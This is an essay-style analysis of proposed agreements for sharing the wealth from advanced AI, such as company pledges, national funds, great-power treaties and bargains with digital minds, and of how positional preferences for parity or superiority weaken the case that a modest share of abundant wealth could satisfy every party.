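# Positional preferences and agreements to share the wealth from AI

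## Why a modest share of AI wealth might satisfy everyone

Advanced artificial intelligence (AI) may come to do most of today's paid work, including research and invention. If that happens, the world economy could grow much faster than it ever has, and somebody will own the resulting wealth. A distribution agreement is a pledge, policy, contract or treaty that settles how the wealth or power created by advanced AI is divided. Several writers have argued that such agreements could be easier to reach than ordinary disputes over money suggest, because the total might become so large that every party would be content with a modest share. A modest share is a small fraction of the whole that is large in absolute terms but small compared with what others receive.

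The argument for modest shares works best for parties who care only about what they have. Some parties also have positional preferences, which concern how their holdings compare with those of others, and more wealth for everyone does not help satisfy them. How much this weakens the argument depends on its details.

### The agreements on offer

The best-known design for a company pledge is the Windfall Clause, proposed in 2020 by Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues at Oxford. Before anyone knows whether it will get rich, a firm that signs the clause promises to give away a set part of its profits if they reach an extraordinary level, such as 1% of the world's economic output. Actual pledges are smaller and vaguer. On 18 October 2026 the AI developer Anthropic committed 5% of its shares to a new public benefit fund, pending stockholder approval. According to Boston 25 News' *AI companies are sketching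 plans to share their wealth*, the stake could rise as the company grows, and the AI firms have not yet worked out who will choose the beneficiaries. Rao (2026) noted in *Anthropic pledges at least 5% of shares to public-benefit fund* that the pledge came ahead of a stock-market listing and as the public was turning against AI. In the same week Elon Musk promised one share of his company SpaceX to every child in America, according to The National's *Anthropic commits 5% stake to 'public benefit fund' amid growing AI backlash* (2026).

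Proposed national funds and incomes would distribute the money through the state, usually as a basic income funded by taxes on an automated economy. Treaties would divide future resources between powers such as the United States and China, and researchers have worked out in theory what the two sides might accept. Deals with AI systems are the most speculative. *Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures*, a 2026 survey of hopeful scenarios for the world after human-level AI, describes "cosmic bargains" in which humanity accepts a bounded part of the universe and its AI successors take the rest.

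None of this wealth is yet large enough for the argument to work. Investors valued Anthropic at close to $1 trillion earlier in 2026, so a 5% share would be worth roughly $50 billion, or about $6 per person worldwide. A modest share becomes attractive only after enormous growth and to parties with the right kind of preferences.

### Utility and diminishing returns

Economists describe a party's preferences with a utility function, which assigns higher numbers to outcomes the party likes better. They value a gamble by multiplying each outcome's number by its probability and adding the results. A party has diminishing returns to resources when each additional unit adds less utility than the one before. For example, an extra thousand dollars can matter much more to a poor family than to a millionaire.

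How fast returns diminish matters a great deal. A resource-satiable preference is one that a limited amount of resources satisfies almost completely, such as the wish for enough food, a comfortable house and good medical care. With logarithmic utility, every doubling of resources is worth the same as the last, so the party always wants more but needs ever larger amounts to get the same benefit. With a linear preference, returns don't diminish, and twice the resources are always twice as good. Somebody who wants the universe to contain as many happy minds as possible has a linear preference, at least until there is no room for more.

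The table below compares the three for a party that could end up with between 1 and 10,000 units of resources. If r is the number of units, the satiable column uses 1 − 1/r, the logarithmic column uses log r, and the linear column uses r. Each column is scaled from 0 for the worst outcome to 100 for the best.

| Units held | Fraction of the total | Satiable | Logarithmic | Linear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
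| 1 | 0.01% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.1% | 90 | 25 | 0.1 |
| 100 | 1% | 99 | 50 | 1 |
| 1,000 | 10% | 99.9 | 75 | 10 |
| 5,000 | 50% | 99.99 | 92.5 | 50 |
| 10,000 | 100% | 100 | 100 | 100 |

The entries also show how each party feels about risk. Because the scale runs from 0 to 100, a gamble with a 50% chance of everything and a 50% chance of 1 unit has a value of 50. A party with logarithmic utility would therefore value the gamble the same as a guaranteed 100 units, which is 1% of the total. A party with linear preferences would need about 5,000 units to give up the gamble, while a satiable party would accept 2.

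### From growth to agreement

Written out as steps, the argument goes roughly like this:

- Advanced AI multiplies the total by a very large factor.
- For each party, returns to further resources diminish.
- Therefore a small fraction of the new total gives each party nearly everything it could get from the whole.
- Trying to take more than that fraction carries a real risk of ending up with little or nothing.
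- Therefore each party does better to accept its fraction than to fight for more.

A little algebra shows how much weight the second step carries. Let T be the total, s the fraction that an agreement offers to one party, p that party's chance of winning everything in a fight, and f what it keeps if it loses. The fight is its outside option, that is, what it expects if there is no agreement. It accepts the offer when

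u(sT) ≥ p·u(T) + (1 − p)·u(f).

For logarithmic utility, this works out to a minimum acceptable fraction of (f/T) raised to the power 1 − p. With even odds, the minimum is 1% if the total is 10,000 times the loser's holdings and 0.1% if it is a million times, so growth makes this party easier to satisfy. For the satiable party in the table, the minimum falls faster, from 0.02% to 0.0002%. For a linear party, it stays at about 50% however large the total becomes, because the prize for fighting grows exactly as fast as the offer. All three will accept less if fighting also destroys part of the total, and this is the only reason the linear party would accept a share smaller than its chance of winning.

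The third step, that a small fraction is nearly as good as the whole, holds fully only for satiable preferences. Under logarithmic utility, a party with 1% of the total is only halfway up the utility scale. It may still accept 1%, but it would do so because it fears losing, and it would prefer more.

### How small a fraction could be enough

The simplest version of the argument concerns generosity by whoever ends up rich. In *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020) imagine an economy so large that 5% of its output would give every human being a basic income of $40,000 a year, along with futuristic health care and entertainment. For the 7.6 billion people alive in 2018, world output would have to reach about 6 quadrillion dollars, which is 50 to 75 times the level at the time, depending on how one converts currencies. Such growth requires about six doublings,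 which would take two centuries at the pace of the past century, when output per person doubled roughly every 35 years. The economist Robin Hanson, whom they cite, has argued that after the arrival of human-level machine intelligence the economy could double every year or even every month.

In such a world, they argue, the amount of altruism matters less than whether there is any at all. A poor state that gives 0.1% of its income in foreign aid changes little. But if a state is so rich that 0.1% would provide an excellent life for everyone on Earth, giving that much changes nearly everything, and going from 0.1% to 10% matters much less than going from zero to 0.1%. They call this minimum "epsilon-magnanimity", after the mathematical symbol for a very small positive quantity. It is enough to satisfy a wide range of resource-satiable values once doing so takes only a minute fraction of total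 resources. The idea applies to more than income. In their example, a planner who cares mostly about cheap meat, and only slightly about animals, permits factory farming while the country is poor. Once the country is rich enough, that slight concern is sufficient to end factory farming, whereas a planner who does not care about animals at all would have no such reason to end it, however rich the country became.

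Several arguments favour a future in which everyone gets at least a modest share of the wealth from AI. Many people whose wants can be met with limited resources would prefer it to the alternatives. It also hedges against moral error, since powerful actors who think a neglected value might matter can honour it with a tiny fraction of their resources. Most people also want to treat others with at least minimal decency. This future could come about through many actors who each keep some influence, or through one very powerful actor who happens to be a little generous. In the second case, everyone else would depend on that actor's goodwill, which is less secure than an agreement.

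### When one side wants everything

Suppose now that one party's wants have no limit. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, consider digital minds that are far better than humans at turning resources into well-being. Such minds could be cheap to run and quick to copy, they could live through thousands of subjective years in one calendar year, and they might lack the boredom and pain that evolution built into people. Anyone who wants to maximise total well-being then has a reason to hand over everything to them, and ordinary humans have an obvious reason to object. The paper compares these policies:

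- **A:** humans get 100% of resources.
- **B:** the digital minds get 100%.
- **C:** the digital minds get 99.99% and humans get 0.01%.

For the maximiser, policy C is about 99.99% as good as B. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that for ordinary humans, C may be more than 90% as desirable as A, given how much wealth digital minds would create. Before anyone knows which side will be more powerful, both sides have a reason to make C more likely and A and B less likely.

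Each side gives up little in the compromise because their preferences differ. The satiable side needs only a small share of the resources, which leaves enough for the linear side, which needs nearly all of them. The survey of positive visions describes a similar idea called "stratified utopia", in which familiar human life keeps the Earth and its surroundings while more exotic values take the distant galaxies, and each gets about 99% of what it wants. An agreement between two parties who both want everything could not give each of them nearly all it wants.

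The figure of 90% for humans should be treated with some care, though. A share of 0.01% is one part in ten thousand, so total wealth has to grow ten-thousandfold just to leave humanity with what it has today. Beyond that point, the figure depends on how human utility rises with wealth. If utility is logarithmic and gains are counted from today's wealth, giving up all but 0.01% means losing four factors of ten, which is a tenth of the total gain only if wealth has grown by forty factors of ten. No ordinary growth forecast comes close to that. Shulman and Bostrom must therefore have something closer to satiable preferences in mind when they speak of an ordinary human perspective. That may well be right for food, health and comfort, but it is much less obvious for everything else that people want.

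They also say that describing a good division is easier than keeping it in place once one side can overpower the other.

### Why a rich world has less reason to fight

The arguments so far explain why a modest share could be good to have, but a negotiator also needs to know whether a party will try to take more than it agreed to. Eric Drexler addresses this question in *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, whose title combines "utopia" with "Pareto improvement", the economists' term for a change that makes at least one party better off and nobody worse off. He compares a world in which total resources grow by 50% with one in which they grow a thousandfold, and asks what either of two actors would gain in each by taking 90% of the total instead of half.

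Suppose two actors start with equal resources and have logarithmic utility. After growth of 50%, a fair half leaves each with 1.5 times its starting resources, while seizing 90% would leave the winner with 2.7 times. The utility gains, in base-10 logarithms, are 0.18 and 0.43, so seizing 90% is worth well over twice as much as the fair half. After thousandfold growth, the fair half leaves each actor with 1,000 times its starting resources, and seizing 90% would leave the winner with 1,800 times. The gains are then 3.00 and 3.26, so seizing 90% is worth only 9% more.

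Suppose that a failed grab leaves an actor at its starting level. After growth of 50%, the actor would try the grab even with a 59% chance of failure, but after thousandfold growth it would try only if that chance were below 8%. If failure meant war and ruin, the actor would tolerate less risk in both cases. Drexler thinks that such greed would provoke opposition, whereas a plan that others see as reasonably fair would attract support and so be more likely to succeed.

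The extra utility from grabbing, about 0.26 factors of ten, is identical in the two worlds. Under logarithmic utility, then, growth leaves the temptation to grab unchanged but increases what a failed grab would lose. Drexler goes further and says that the difference between 50% and 90% itself comes to look small. He does not trust the logarithm here because it implies that a person on $100,000 a year should care as much about turning a windfall of $100 million a year into $200 million as about going from $100,000 to $200,000, and hardly anyone does. When people look ahead from their present position, their utility seems to flatten more quickly than a logarithm. That helps his case, provided they make one big decision now. If they decide again after each stage of growth, they will look at each stage from a richer starting point, and the next doubling may tempt them as much as the last.

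### A coin flip between two powers

The most explicit calculation is in *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (March 2026), published by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to very capable AI. In its example, the United States and China each hold 10 units of resources, and each has a 50% chance of gaining a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to take control of nearly all resources. The winner would get 10,000 units and the loser would fall to 1. Alternatively, they could agree in advance to take 5,000 each.

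With logarithmic utility, the race is worth as much to each side as a guaranteed 100 units, so an even split gives each side fifty times the least it would accept. Together they need only 200 units to do as well as in the race, which leaves a surplus of 9,800 to divide. The bargaining range, the set of divisions that both sides prefer to the race, runs from 1% to 99% of the total for either side.

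The range of acceptable splits narrows as the odds move away from even. The surplus is 98% of the total at even odds, 60% if the United States has a 90% chance of winning, 37% at 95%, and about 9% at 99%. Both sides would accept an even split as long as neither's chance of winning exceeds about 92%. Some deal always exists in the model, but at 99% the United States would demand at least 91% of the total, while China would accept about 0.01%.

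Forethought concludes that the powers should agree early. Each side's best estimate of tomorrow's odds is today's odds, since the estimate already includes any change it expects. But news can still shift them. If the odds start at 50% and news moves them to either 90% or 10%, the surplus drops from 9,800 units to about 6,000 in both cases. On average, waiting shrinks the gains, even for a side that is behind and hopes for better luck. Bostrom and colleagues had similarly argued, in more general terms, that while nobody knows who will build advanced AI first, most actors should welcome something like an insurance scheme that shares the winnings. They extended the argument to power, reasoning that most people would prefer certain control over their own life to a 10% chance of controlling ten lives.

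The calculation omits enforcement, which is a serious difficulty between great powers. It also depends on Forethought's assumption that both governments have logarithmic utility, meaning that they care about the order of magnitude of what they control. Most of the surplus comes from this assumption. With linear preferences, the race in the example has an expected value of 5,000.5 units, half a unit more than the even split, so each side would slightly prefer to race unless racing destroyed something.

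### Do people ever have enough?

One objection is that people in rich countries are far wealthier than their ancestors, yet do not behave as though their selfish wants were nearly satisfied. Barnett (2023) raised this point in the discussion following his *AI alignment shouldn't be conflated with AI moral achievement*, which distinguished getting AI systems to do what people want from getting them to do good. He argued that people spend the great majority of their income on themselves, their families and their friends, and that it is not obvious that they give away a larger fraction than poorer generations did, though he did not claim that the matter was settled.

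One reply is that past growth is a poor test of whether people can have enough, because incomes ten or twenty times those of earlier centuries still leave people with illness, ageing, small apartments and jobs they would rather not do. Somebody with a thousand times today's income might run short of personal uses for it, and only wants that have no limit, such as moral projects, would then absorb the rest. This is plausible, but it is a guess, since hardly anyone has had an income that large.

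A better reply is that steady charitable giving is compatible with returns that diminish quite fast. Suppose a person has logarithmic utility both in their own consumption and in the good they do for others, with weights of 98 and 2. They would do best to spend 98% of their income on themselves and 2% on others, however rich they were. If they became a thousand times richer, the split would stay the same, but each extra dollar would be worth a thousandth as much to them in either use. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026), a companion piece from February, notes that people today do seem to spend fixed fractions in this way, whatever a charity can achieve with each dollar. Barnett's observation is therefore good evidence against full satiation at present incomes but weak evidence against diminishing returns. It weakens the 0.01% version of the argument, which needs satiation,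 more than the coin-flip version, which needs only diminishing returns.

The same February piece contains a problem for modest shares that is probably more serious. It models a person who spends money on basics, such as food and shelter, and on something with no natural limit, such as simulated copies of themselves. If x is the money spent on basics and y the money spent on copies, utility is √x + 0.025y. (The full model also includes a shared moral good, which each person values too little to buy alone.) The extra utility from another dollar of basics is 1/(2√x), which falls to 0.025 when x reaches 400, so the person spends the first $400 on basics and everything after that on copies. Somebody with $300 looks satiable, since each dollar adds less utility than the last, but somebody with $10,000 spends $9,600 on copies, gets 240 of their 260 units of utility from them, and gains the same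 utility from each further dollar.

Forethought expects that if very rich people have any linear preferences at all, these will determine most of their spending, because their satiable preferences will be met first. It adds that resources may drift towards people with linear preferences, who are readier to take risky bets with high rewards and can buy out those who prefer safety. Forethought says it is very uncertain about what people will want after a transition to advanced AI, which seems right. Still, even a small linear preference would be enough to dominate a person's spending once they were rich enough, though no one could have predicted this from watching the same person in poverty.

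An agreement can still work when one side has linear preferences. In the March piece's example, Annie and Bob will each hold either 100 units or 10, with equal probability. Annie's utility is linear and Bob's is logarithmic. If Bob gives Annie 30 units in the rich case and she gives him 8 in the poor case, her expected holdings rise from 55 to 66, and the value of his position, expressed as a guaranteed amount, rises from 31.6 to 35.5. Both gain because Annie takes on risk that Bob wants to avoid. Policy C relies on the same logic, which suggests that modest shares have the best prospects where the parties differ in how much they can use. The survey of positive visions identifies a limit, however. Trade between bounded and unbounded parties works while there are resources to spare, and there are none once the unbounded party wants the resources that the others live on.

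### Having and comparing

In all these calculations, a party's utility depends only on its own holdings. The fact that China would also have 5,000 units does not affect whether the United States prefers 5,000 to a coin flip, nor does it matter to humans accepting 0.01% that somebody else has 9,999 times as much.

The proponents know this, and most of them mention it. Drexler lists positional goods among the factors that can limit the alignment of goals. He thinks vast growth would reduce the problem somewhat, because everyone could then have a high standard of living despite large gaps in wealth, but he regards the desire for power over others as a harder case. Shulman and Bostrom remark in passing that the pleasure people take in relative status is "structurally scarce". Bostrom and colleagues restrict epsilon-magnanimity to values that have no direct opposition and compete with others only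 for resources. If two people each want to rank above the other, their wishes are directly opposed and don't meet that condition.

*Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures* is the most explicit about what these arguments depend on, and groups them under the heading of abundance that aligns incentives. Power must remain spread widely enough that no single actor can impose an outcome, defence must be cheaper than attack, and the parties must believe in the coming growth early enough to act on it. They must also have diminishing returns and "care more about absolute gains than relative position". According to a footnote, caring more about relative position is worse than having linear utility, because status is zero-sum and abundance doesn't change that. A party with linear utility gains something when the total grows, but a party that cares only about its ratio to a rival gains nothing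 if both their holdings grow a thousandfold.

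## What makes a preference positional

Long before AI, people asked whether growth could satisfy everyone. In 1958 the economist Roy Harrod distinguished wealth that everyone could eventually have from what he called oligarchic wealth, such as a home in the most desirable part of New York, which only a minority could ever have. Fred Hirsch built on this distinction in *Social Limits to Growth* (1976), which introduced the term "positional good".

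Hirsch wanted to explain why people kept believing in growth even though its results disappointed them. He divided the economy into a material part, where better technology keeps raising output, and a positional part. The positional part consists of goods, jobs and social relationships that are scarce "in some absolute or socially imposed sense" or that get worse as more people use them. Growth first meets the need for food, clothing and shelter. People then turn to suburban houses, superior jobs and status symbols, and since there cannot be many more of these, they compete ever harder for them. As Hirsch put it, "what each of us can achieve, all cannot" (quoted in Xiao 2026, *Allocating Positional Goods*). He also thought that disputes over distribution had mattered less while growth was making everyone better off, and that they would return strongly as more of what people wanted became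 positional. The argument for modest shares of AI wealth also depends on distribution mattering less when growth makes everyone better off.

### Two meanings of "positional good"

Hirsch never gave a compact definition of a positional good. Tyssedal (2025), in *What is a positional good?*, argues that he meant scarce goods whose supply can be increased little or not at all without a loss of quality, at least in the short or medium term. The limit can be physical, as with beautiful landscapes and Old Master paintings, or social. A status symbol no longer confers status when everybody has one, and an undiscovered tourist destination is no longer undiscovered once enough tourists find it, even if the place is as beautiful as before.

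Philosophers mostly use a different definition, which Harry Brighouse and Adam Swift proposed in 2006. Under this definition, a good is positional if its absolute value to its holder depends on the holder's place in the distribution of that good. Their main examples are education, legal representation and the means of political influence, all of which people use to compete for something else. A decent lawyer is worth much less against a brilliant one than against a bad one. In *More on Positional Goods*, a blog post containing the abstract of an early draft, Brighouse (posting as Harry, 2004) wrote that such goods "fuse concerns with absolutes and relativities". For example, somebody may lose a house, which is an absolute loss, because the other side has a better lawyer.

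Tyssedal considers Hirsch's concept more basic, because place in the distribution of education matters mainly when attractive jobs are scarce. He seems right that the scarcity explains why place matters. But Brighouse and Swift's definition is more practical for distribution agreements, because it directly describes how one party's gain can reduce the value of what another party already holds. Calling Hirsch's goods "fixed-supply goods", as Tyssedal suggests, distinguishes them from positional goods in Brighouse and Swift's sense.

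Both definitions classify goods, but whether an agreement succeeds depends on what the parties want. Two collectors may bid for the same painting, one because he loves it and the other to keep his neighbour from having it. Distinguishing between them requires a test for preferences.

### The scaling test

A preference is purely positional if multiplying everyone's holdings by the same factor leaves its satisfaction unchanged. If x₁ to xₙ are the holdings of n parties and u is the satisfaction of one of them, the condition is

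u(kx₁, …, kxₙ) = u(x₁, …, xₙ) for every k > 0.

Suppose party A holds 60 units and party B holds 40. The table shows four measures of A's standing at the start, after both holdings grow a hundredfold, and after each party instead receives an extra 1,000 units.

| Measure of A's standing | 60 and 40 | Both × 100 | Both + 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank | first | first | first |
| Ratio to B | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.02 |
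| Share of the total | 60% | 60% | 50.5% |
| Gap over B | 20 | 2,000 | 20 |

Preferences over rank, ratio and share pass the test. A preference over the gap fails, because the gap grows with the total. If everyone's holdings rise in proportion, a party that is behind and cares about the gap becomes worse off by its own standard. Such a preference is still positional in the wider sense, since it concerns how A's holdings compare with B's. A universal dividend from AI wealth, paid equally to everyone, would leave the gap unchanged but almost remove the complaint of a party that cares about the ratio.

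The measures that pass also differ from each other. Rank changes only when one party overtakes another, so a party in first place has nothing more to gain. A ratio has no upper limit, so a party that wants the highest possible ratio can always gain more. With two parties, a party's share and its ratio to the other always move together, but with three they may not. If A and B hold 40 each and C holds 20, and C then gives 5 to each of the others, A's share rises from 40% to 45% while its ratio to B stays at 1. *Status substitution and conspicuous consumption* (Ghiglino and Langtry, 2026) distinguishes earlier models in which people care about their consumption relative to the average from those in which they care about their rank. Its own model uses a ratio between groups, in which people gain status when their group's average consumption is high compared with another group's. Someone can therefore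 have a positional preference on behalf of a group, a company or a country while caring little about personal rank.

Besides passing the test, a positional preference has to concern both the party's own place, or that of a group it belongs to, and what other parties hold. Somebody who wants every income in a distant country to be equal would pass the test, since proportional growth there would leave them unmoved, but their own standing is not at issue. The economist Robert Frank's definition, the usual one in economics, counts a good as positional if its value depends heavily on how it compares with others of its kind. Tyssedal points out that a pair of headphones can sound worse after one has tried a better pair. This comparison is between products and would happen even if nobody else owned headphones.

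Most preferences are only partly positional. A person may want a large house for the space and also want it to be larger than the neighbours' houses. Doubling the size of every house on the street would give that person more space but would not change how their house ranks.

### Wanting parity and wanting superiority

A party may want parity, which means not being below others, or superiority, which means being above them. *Positional Goods and Social Equality* (Cass 2023) quotes an example of parity from Adam Smith. In Smith's time a respectable day labourer would have been ashamed to appear in public without a linen shirt, although the Greeks and Romans had lived comfortably without linen. The labourer needed a shirt because other people had them, but he did not need a finer one than theirs. Cass imagines a very wealthy society where people need a cashmere shirt and crocodile-leather shoes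 to avoid the same shame. Growth makes shirts cheaper, but it may also raise the standard people have to meet.

Whether two parties can both get what they want depends on which of these preferences each has. The table covers an even split and a 60–40 split in favour of A.

| A wants | B wants | Even split satisfies | 60–40 split satisfies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parity | Parity | both | A only |
| Superiority | Superiority | neither | A only |
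| Superiority | Parity | B only | A only |
| Superiority | Enough for itself | B, if 50 is enough | both, if 40 is enough for B |

Equal division satisfies everyone who wants parity, however many parties there are. If two parties each want to lead on the same measure, no division can satisfy both. The same is true if one party wants to lead and the other wants only to avoid being behind, as in the third row. When one party wants to lead, both can be satisfied only if the other does not mind being behind.

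Everyone can share equal citizenship. Cass describes it as a rank because holding it means being neither above nor below other citizens, and giving it to one more person doesn't make the others less equal. In a hierarchy, by contrast, high status requires other positions beneath it, as John Rawls observed in a passage Cass quotes, so anyone who seeks it in effect supports an arrangement in which others have less.

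The difference between parity and superiority can be written as a rule for counting ties. Xiao studies a seller who offers status in tiers, as airlines do with priority boarding, and defines a buyer's status as the fraction of people below plus half the fraction on the same tier. If half the population is on each of two tiers, people on the upper tier have a status of 0.5 + 0.25 = 0.75 and people on the lower have 0.25. If the seller merges the tiers, everyone has 0.5. The average is 0.5 in both cases, and no arrangement of tiers can raise it. If ties counted in full, equality would give everyone a status of 1, which is how a party that wants parity sees it. If ties counted for nothing, equality would give everyone 0, which is how a party that wants superiority sees it. Xiao mentions an earlier model by Nicole Immorlica and colleagues that is close to this last case. In that model, people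 on the same tier lower each other's status, so merging tiers gives everyone in them the status of the lowest member.

### A formula for minding the difference

Experimental economists needed a utility function that included such comparisons because selfishness explained only some of their results. People use their bargaining power fully in competitive markets but hold back when they bargain one to one. They free-ride on others' contributions to a common project, but cooperation becomes stable once they can punish free riders, even though punishing costs them money. In *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation*, Fehr and Schmidt (1999) showed that assuming some people care about equity could explain all these results. The rules of the situation determine whether these people or the selfish ones shape the outcome.

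For person i in a group of n people, with payoffs x₁ to xₙ, their function is

Uᵢ = xᵢ − [αᵢ/(n − 1)] · Σ max(xⱼ − xᵢ, 0) − [βᵢ/(n − 1)] · Σ max(xᵢ − xⱼ, 0),

where both sums run over all the other people j. The first term is the person's own payoff, which counts in full. The second adds up the amounts by which others are ahead, divides by the number of others so that group size does not matter, and multiplies the result by αᵢ, the person's dislike of being behind. The third does the same for everyone who is behind i, and βᵢ is the dislike of being ahead. The function assumes that β is at least 0, that it is below 1, and that it is no larger than α, so being behind hurts at least as much as being ahead. The upper limit rules out somebody who would burn a dollar simply to be less far ahead.

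Suppose one person proposes a division of $100 and a responder can accept or reject it. If the responder rejects it, both get nothing. An offer of $20 leaves the responder $60 behind, so accepting is worth 20 − 60α, while rejecting is worth 0. The responder therefore rejects the offer if α is greater than one third.

The sign of β describes how a person feels about being ahead. If α is positive and β is zero, the person dislikes being behind but is indifferent to being ahead, so in effect they want parity as well as money. If β is positive, they also dislike being ahead. The function excludes negative values of β, which would describe someone who enjoys being ahead and so wants superiority.

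The function fails the scaling test because its comparison terms are gaps. Multiplying every payoff by 1,000 also multiplies utility by 1,000, but the responder's choice does not change, since 20,000 − 60,000α is negative for exactly the same values of α. If the offer grows while the alternative stays fixed, growth can even make the offer less acceptable. Suppose a party with an α of only 0.02 receives 1% of the total and its rival gets the rest. Its utility is about −2 when the total is 200 units and −96 when the total is 10,000, so it would increasingly prefer that both sides had nothing. This is not a sensible forecast for treaties or companies, as the function was designed to explain behaviour in economic games and its linear form is unlikely to hold over such a range. Still, anyone who claims that abundance will soften comparisons first has to decide how those comparisons scale.

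### Telling positional preferences from their neighbours

Several other motives can lead to the same demands. The next table shows how a party would judge three changes if it and its rival each started with 100 units. The row for superiority assumes that the party measures its lead by the ratio of its holdings to its rival's.

| Motive | Both rise to 1,000 | Only the rival rises, to 200 | Only the rival falls, to 50 |
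|---|---|---|---|
| Linear preference | better | same | same |
| Wanting parity | same | worse | same |
| Wanting superiority | same | worse | better |
| Spite | worse | worse | better |
| Belief in equal shares | same | worse | worse |
| Wanting a unique painting | same | worse | better |

A party with a linear preference always wants more, but it doesn't care how rich others are except where their money could have gone to its own project. When the total is fixed, this party is hard to tell apart from one that wants the largest possible share, because every unit a rival gets is one it can't have. The two choose differently when the total can change. Offered either half of 20 units or 1% of 10,000, a linear party takes the 1% because 100 units is more than 10, while a party that cares only about its share takes the half. So when a party keeps demanding more, negotiators need to know how it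 would respond to a larger total before they can tell which kind it is.

Spite is the wish that a rival have less, regardless of how much one has. A spiteful party dislikes growth that makes both sides richer, whereas a party that wants superiority would welcome such growth if its own holdings grew faster. But a party that wants a better relative position can still act as a spiteful one would. For example, a party with 40 units that wants parity with a rival who has 60 could spend 10 to destroy 30 of the rival's, leaving each with 30. It would then stop, while a spiteful party would keep destroying the rival's holdings.

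Envy is missing from the table because it is a feeling, the pain of seeing somebody else with an advantage. It can lead a person to want parity, superiority or simply to see the other person brought down. Tyssedal reports that Hirsch listed envy as one of several motives for seeking scarce goods, along with emulation and pride. A government that worries about a rival's larger army may have a strong positional preference without envying anybody.

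Swapping the parties' positions distinguishes a belief in fairness from a wish for parity. Someone who believes in equal shares objects as much to 60–40 as to 40–60, while someone who wants parity for themselves objects only when they get the 40. Fehr and Schmidt's function falls between the two. When β is positive, people mind being ahead as well as behind, but they don't count gaps between other people. A belief in fairness may also favor unequal shares. Someone who thinks that shares should follow contribution or risk might accept 1% as fair and reject an even split.

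The last row is the most troublesome because it matches the row for superiority. If two people want the same painting, money matters to each only for outbidding the other. Raising both fortunes tenfold would only raise the price. The art lover therefore has an absolute preference over paintings that produces a positional preference over money. We can't tell whether such people care about standing by watching how they deal with money. We could tell from how they reacted if the rival lost interest in the painting, which would satisfy the art lover but disappoint someone who wanted to beat the rival.

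### Five hard cases

An Olympic medal is about as positional as a good can be. Cass calls such goods "position-defined", because having one means holding a certain position. Winning a race means beating everyone else, so if every runner became twice as fast, the same person would still win. Giving every competitor a gold medal would not spread the good more widely, because the medal would no longer distinguish anyone. Athletes can also have absolute aims, such as finishing within a certain time, which they can all achieve together.

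The supply of Old Master paintings is fixed, but wanting one is not always a positional preference. Many people want an Old Master for its beauty or because a particular painter touched the canvas, and neither reason depends on what other people own. The painting is a positional good in Hirsch's sense but may not be one in Brighouse and Swift's. A collector who wants to own the only one does have a positional preference, because a second original of equal quality would spoil his satisfaction.

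Only part of a university degree's value is positional. What the student learns remains useful or enjoyable however many others learn it, but the degree is less useful for getting a job when competitors have better ones. Cass calls goods whose value depends on place in this way "position-sensitive", meaning that the link between place and value depends on circumstances that people could change. Brighouse and Swift noted that equal wages would break the link between relative education and income, and that assigning jobs by lottery would weaken its link to interesting work. More good jobs would also make relative education matter less. In Tyssedal's example, ten applicants with different amounts of education compete for three attractive jobs, and the three best educated are hired. Only rank counts, so narrowing the differences in education or giving everyone more of it changes nothing if the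 order stays the same. He uses the example against Brighouse and Swift's claim that reducing the advantage of those at the top benefits those below in some respect. The objection works when employers look only at order. Where outcomes also depend on the size of the difference, as they might between two lawyers in court, narrowing the gap can help the weaker side.

An army resembles the lawyer more than the medal. Its value in a conflict depends on the forces it faces, so doubling both sides' armies may leave the balance unchanged at twice the cost. But a state may ultimately want its army for security, an absolute good that both sides can have. If defending is easier than attacking, equal forces can make both states safe. If a state with a small advantage can win by striking first, each state has a reason to want superiority, even if it has no interest in prestige. Whether two states that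 want security make compatible demands therefore depends on military technology.

A seat on a governing board gives its holder a share of control. Multiplying every member's votes by ten changes no one's share, and increasing the board from five seats to fifty reduces each member's share of the votes from 20% to 2%. Hirsch counted leadership jobs among his positional goods and thought that people enjoy shared leadership less than sole leadership. But members can want different things from a seat. One may want an equal voice, which everyone can have, another may want a majority, which only one side can have, and a third may want only a veto over matters that affect it. A member's share of the votes can also differ from its power to decide. If three members hold 49%, 49% and 2% of the votes and decisions need a majority, any two of them can win together, so the smallest has as much power as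 the others. A party that cares about control would be satisfied with 2% here, but one that cares about visible rank would not.

### Why a small fraction cannot buy superiority

Bostrom and colleagues would have rich actors satisfy certain values at tiny cost. These values must compete with others only for resources, so that the only serious objection to satisfying them is the cost. Health care for the poor is an example. Whoever pays for it would rather have spent the money on something else, but usually doesn't object to poor people being healthy, so the conflict disappears once the amount of money becomes trivial.

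Two parties that each want to be ahead of the other cannot both be satisfied. Suppose a benefactor has 10,000 units and wants to satisfy two such parties, which compare themselves only with each other. The benefactor can give one of them 2 units and the other 1, or 2,000 and 1,000, and in either case the one with less will be dissatisfied. Making resources cheaper doesn't help, because one party can succeed only if the other fails.

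Parity is a less clear case, because the share of the total it requires depends on the reference group, the people or states with whom a party compares itself. If the two parties want only to be level with each other, parity is like any other modest want, and the benefactor can satisfy both with 1 unit each, together 0.02% of the total. If they also compare themselves with the benefactor, all three must hold the same amount. They can all have parity at once, but each needs a third of the total, however large it grows.

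Bostrom and colleagues recognise in the same paper that rank may change a good deal during a transition to advanced AI. They distinguish concentration, in which wealth or influence becomes more unequal, from permutation, in which others replace those who are rich or powerful now. They think both are more likely to reach extremes during such a transition than in ordinary times. These shifts would be the only part of the transition that mattered to a party with purely positional preferences.

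A desire for superiority can fit into an agreement if the other side does not mind. Shulman and Bostrom describe a bargain in which digital minds get 99.99% of resources and humans get 0.01%. The digital minds could want to be above humans without endangering the deal, because it already places them there. But if humans wanted parity, that would be enough to prevent the deal.

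## Why people care how they stand relative to others

Whether humans would insist on parity with much richer digital minds depends on why they want parity. Some may care about their standing for its own sake, and others because it gets them something else, such as a house, a partner or protection. *Social Norms and Preferences* (Postlewaite 2010) separates what people want directly, their deep preferences, from what they choose once they take other people's responses into account. Postlewaite would rather stay at home and watch television, but he goes to work because his employer pays him only if he turns up. People can care about rank in either way. A party that wants rank only to get something else might accept that thing directly, but a party that wants rank itself would not.

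### Status as an end in itself

Postlewaite describes a video game player who beats the highest score on record and is elated, even if nobody else will ever know. The player gains no obvious practical advantage. Postlewaite thinks evolution best explains such feelings.

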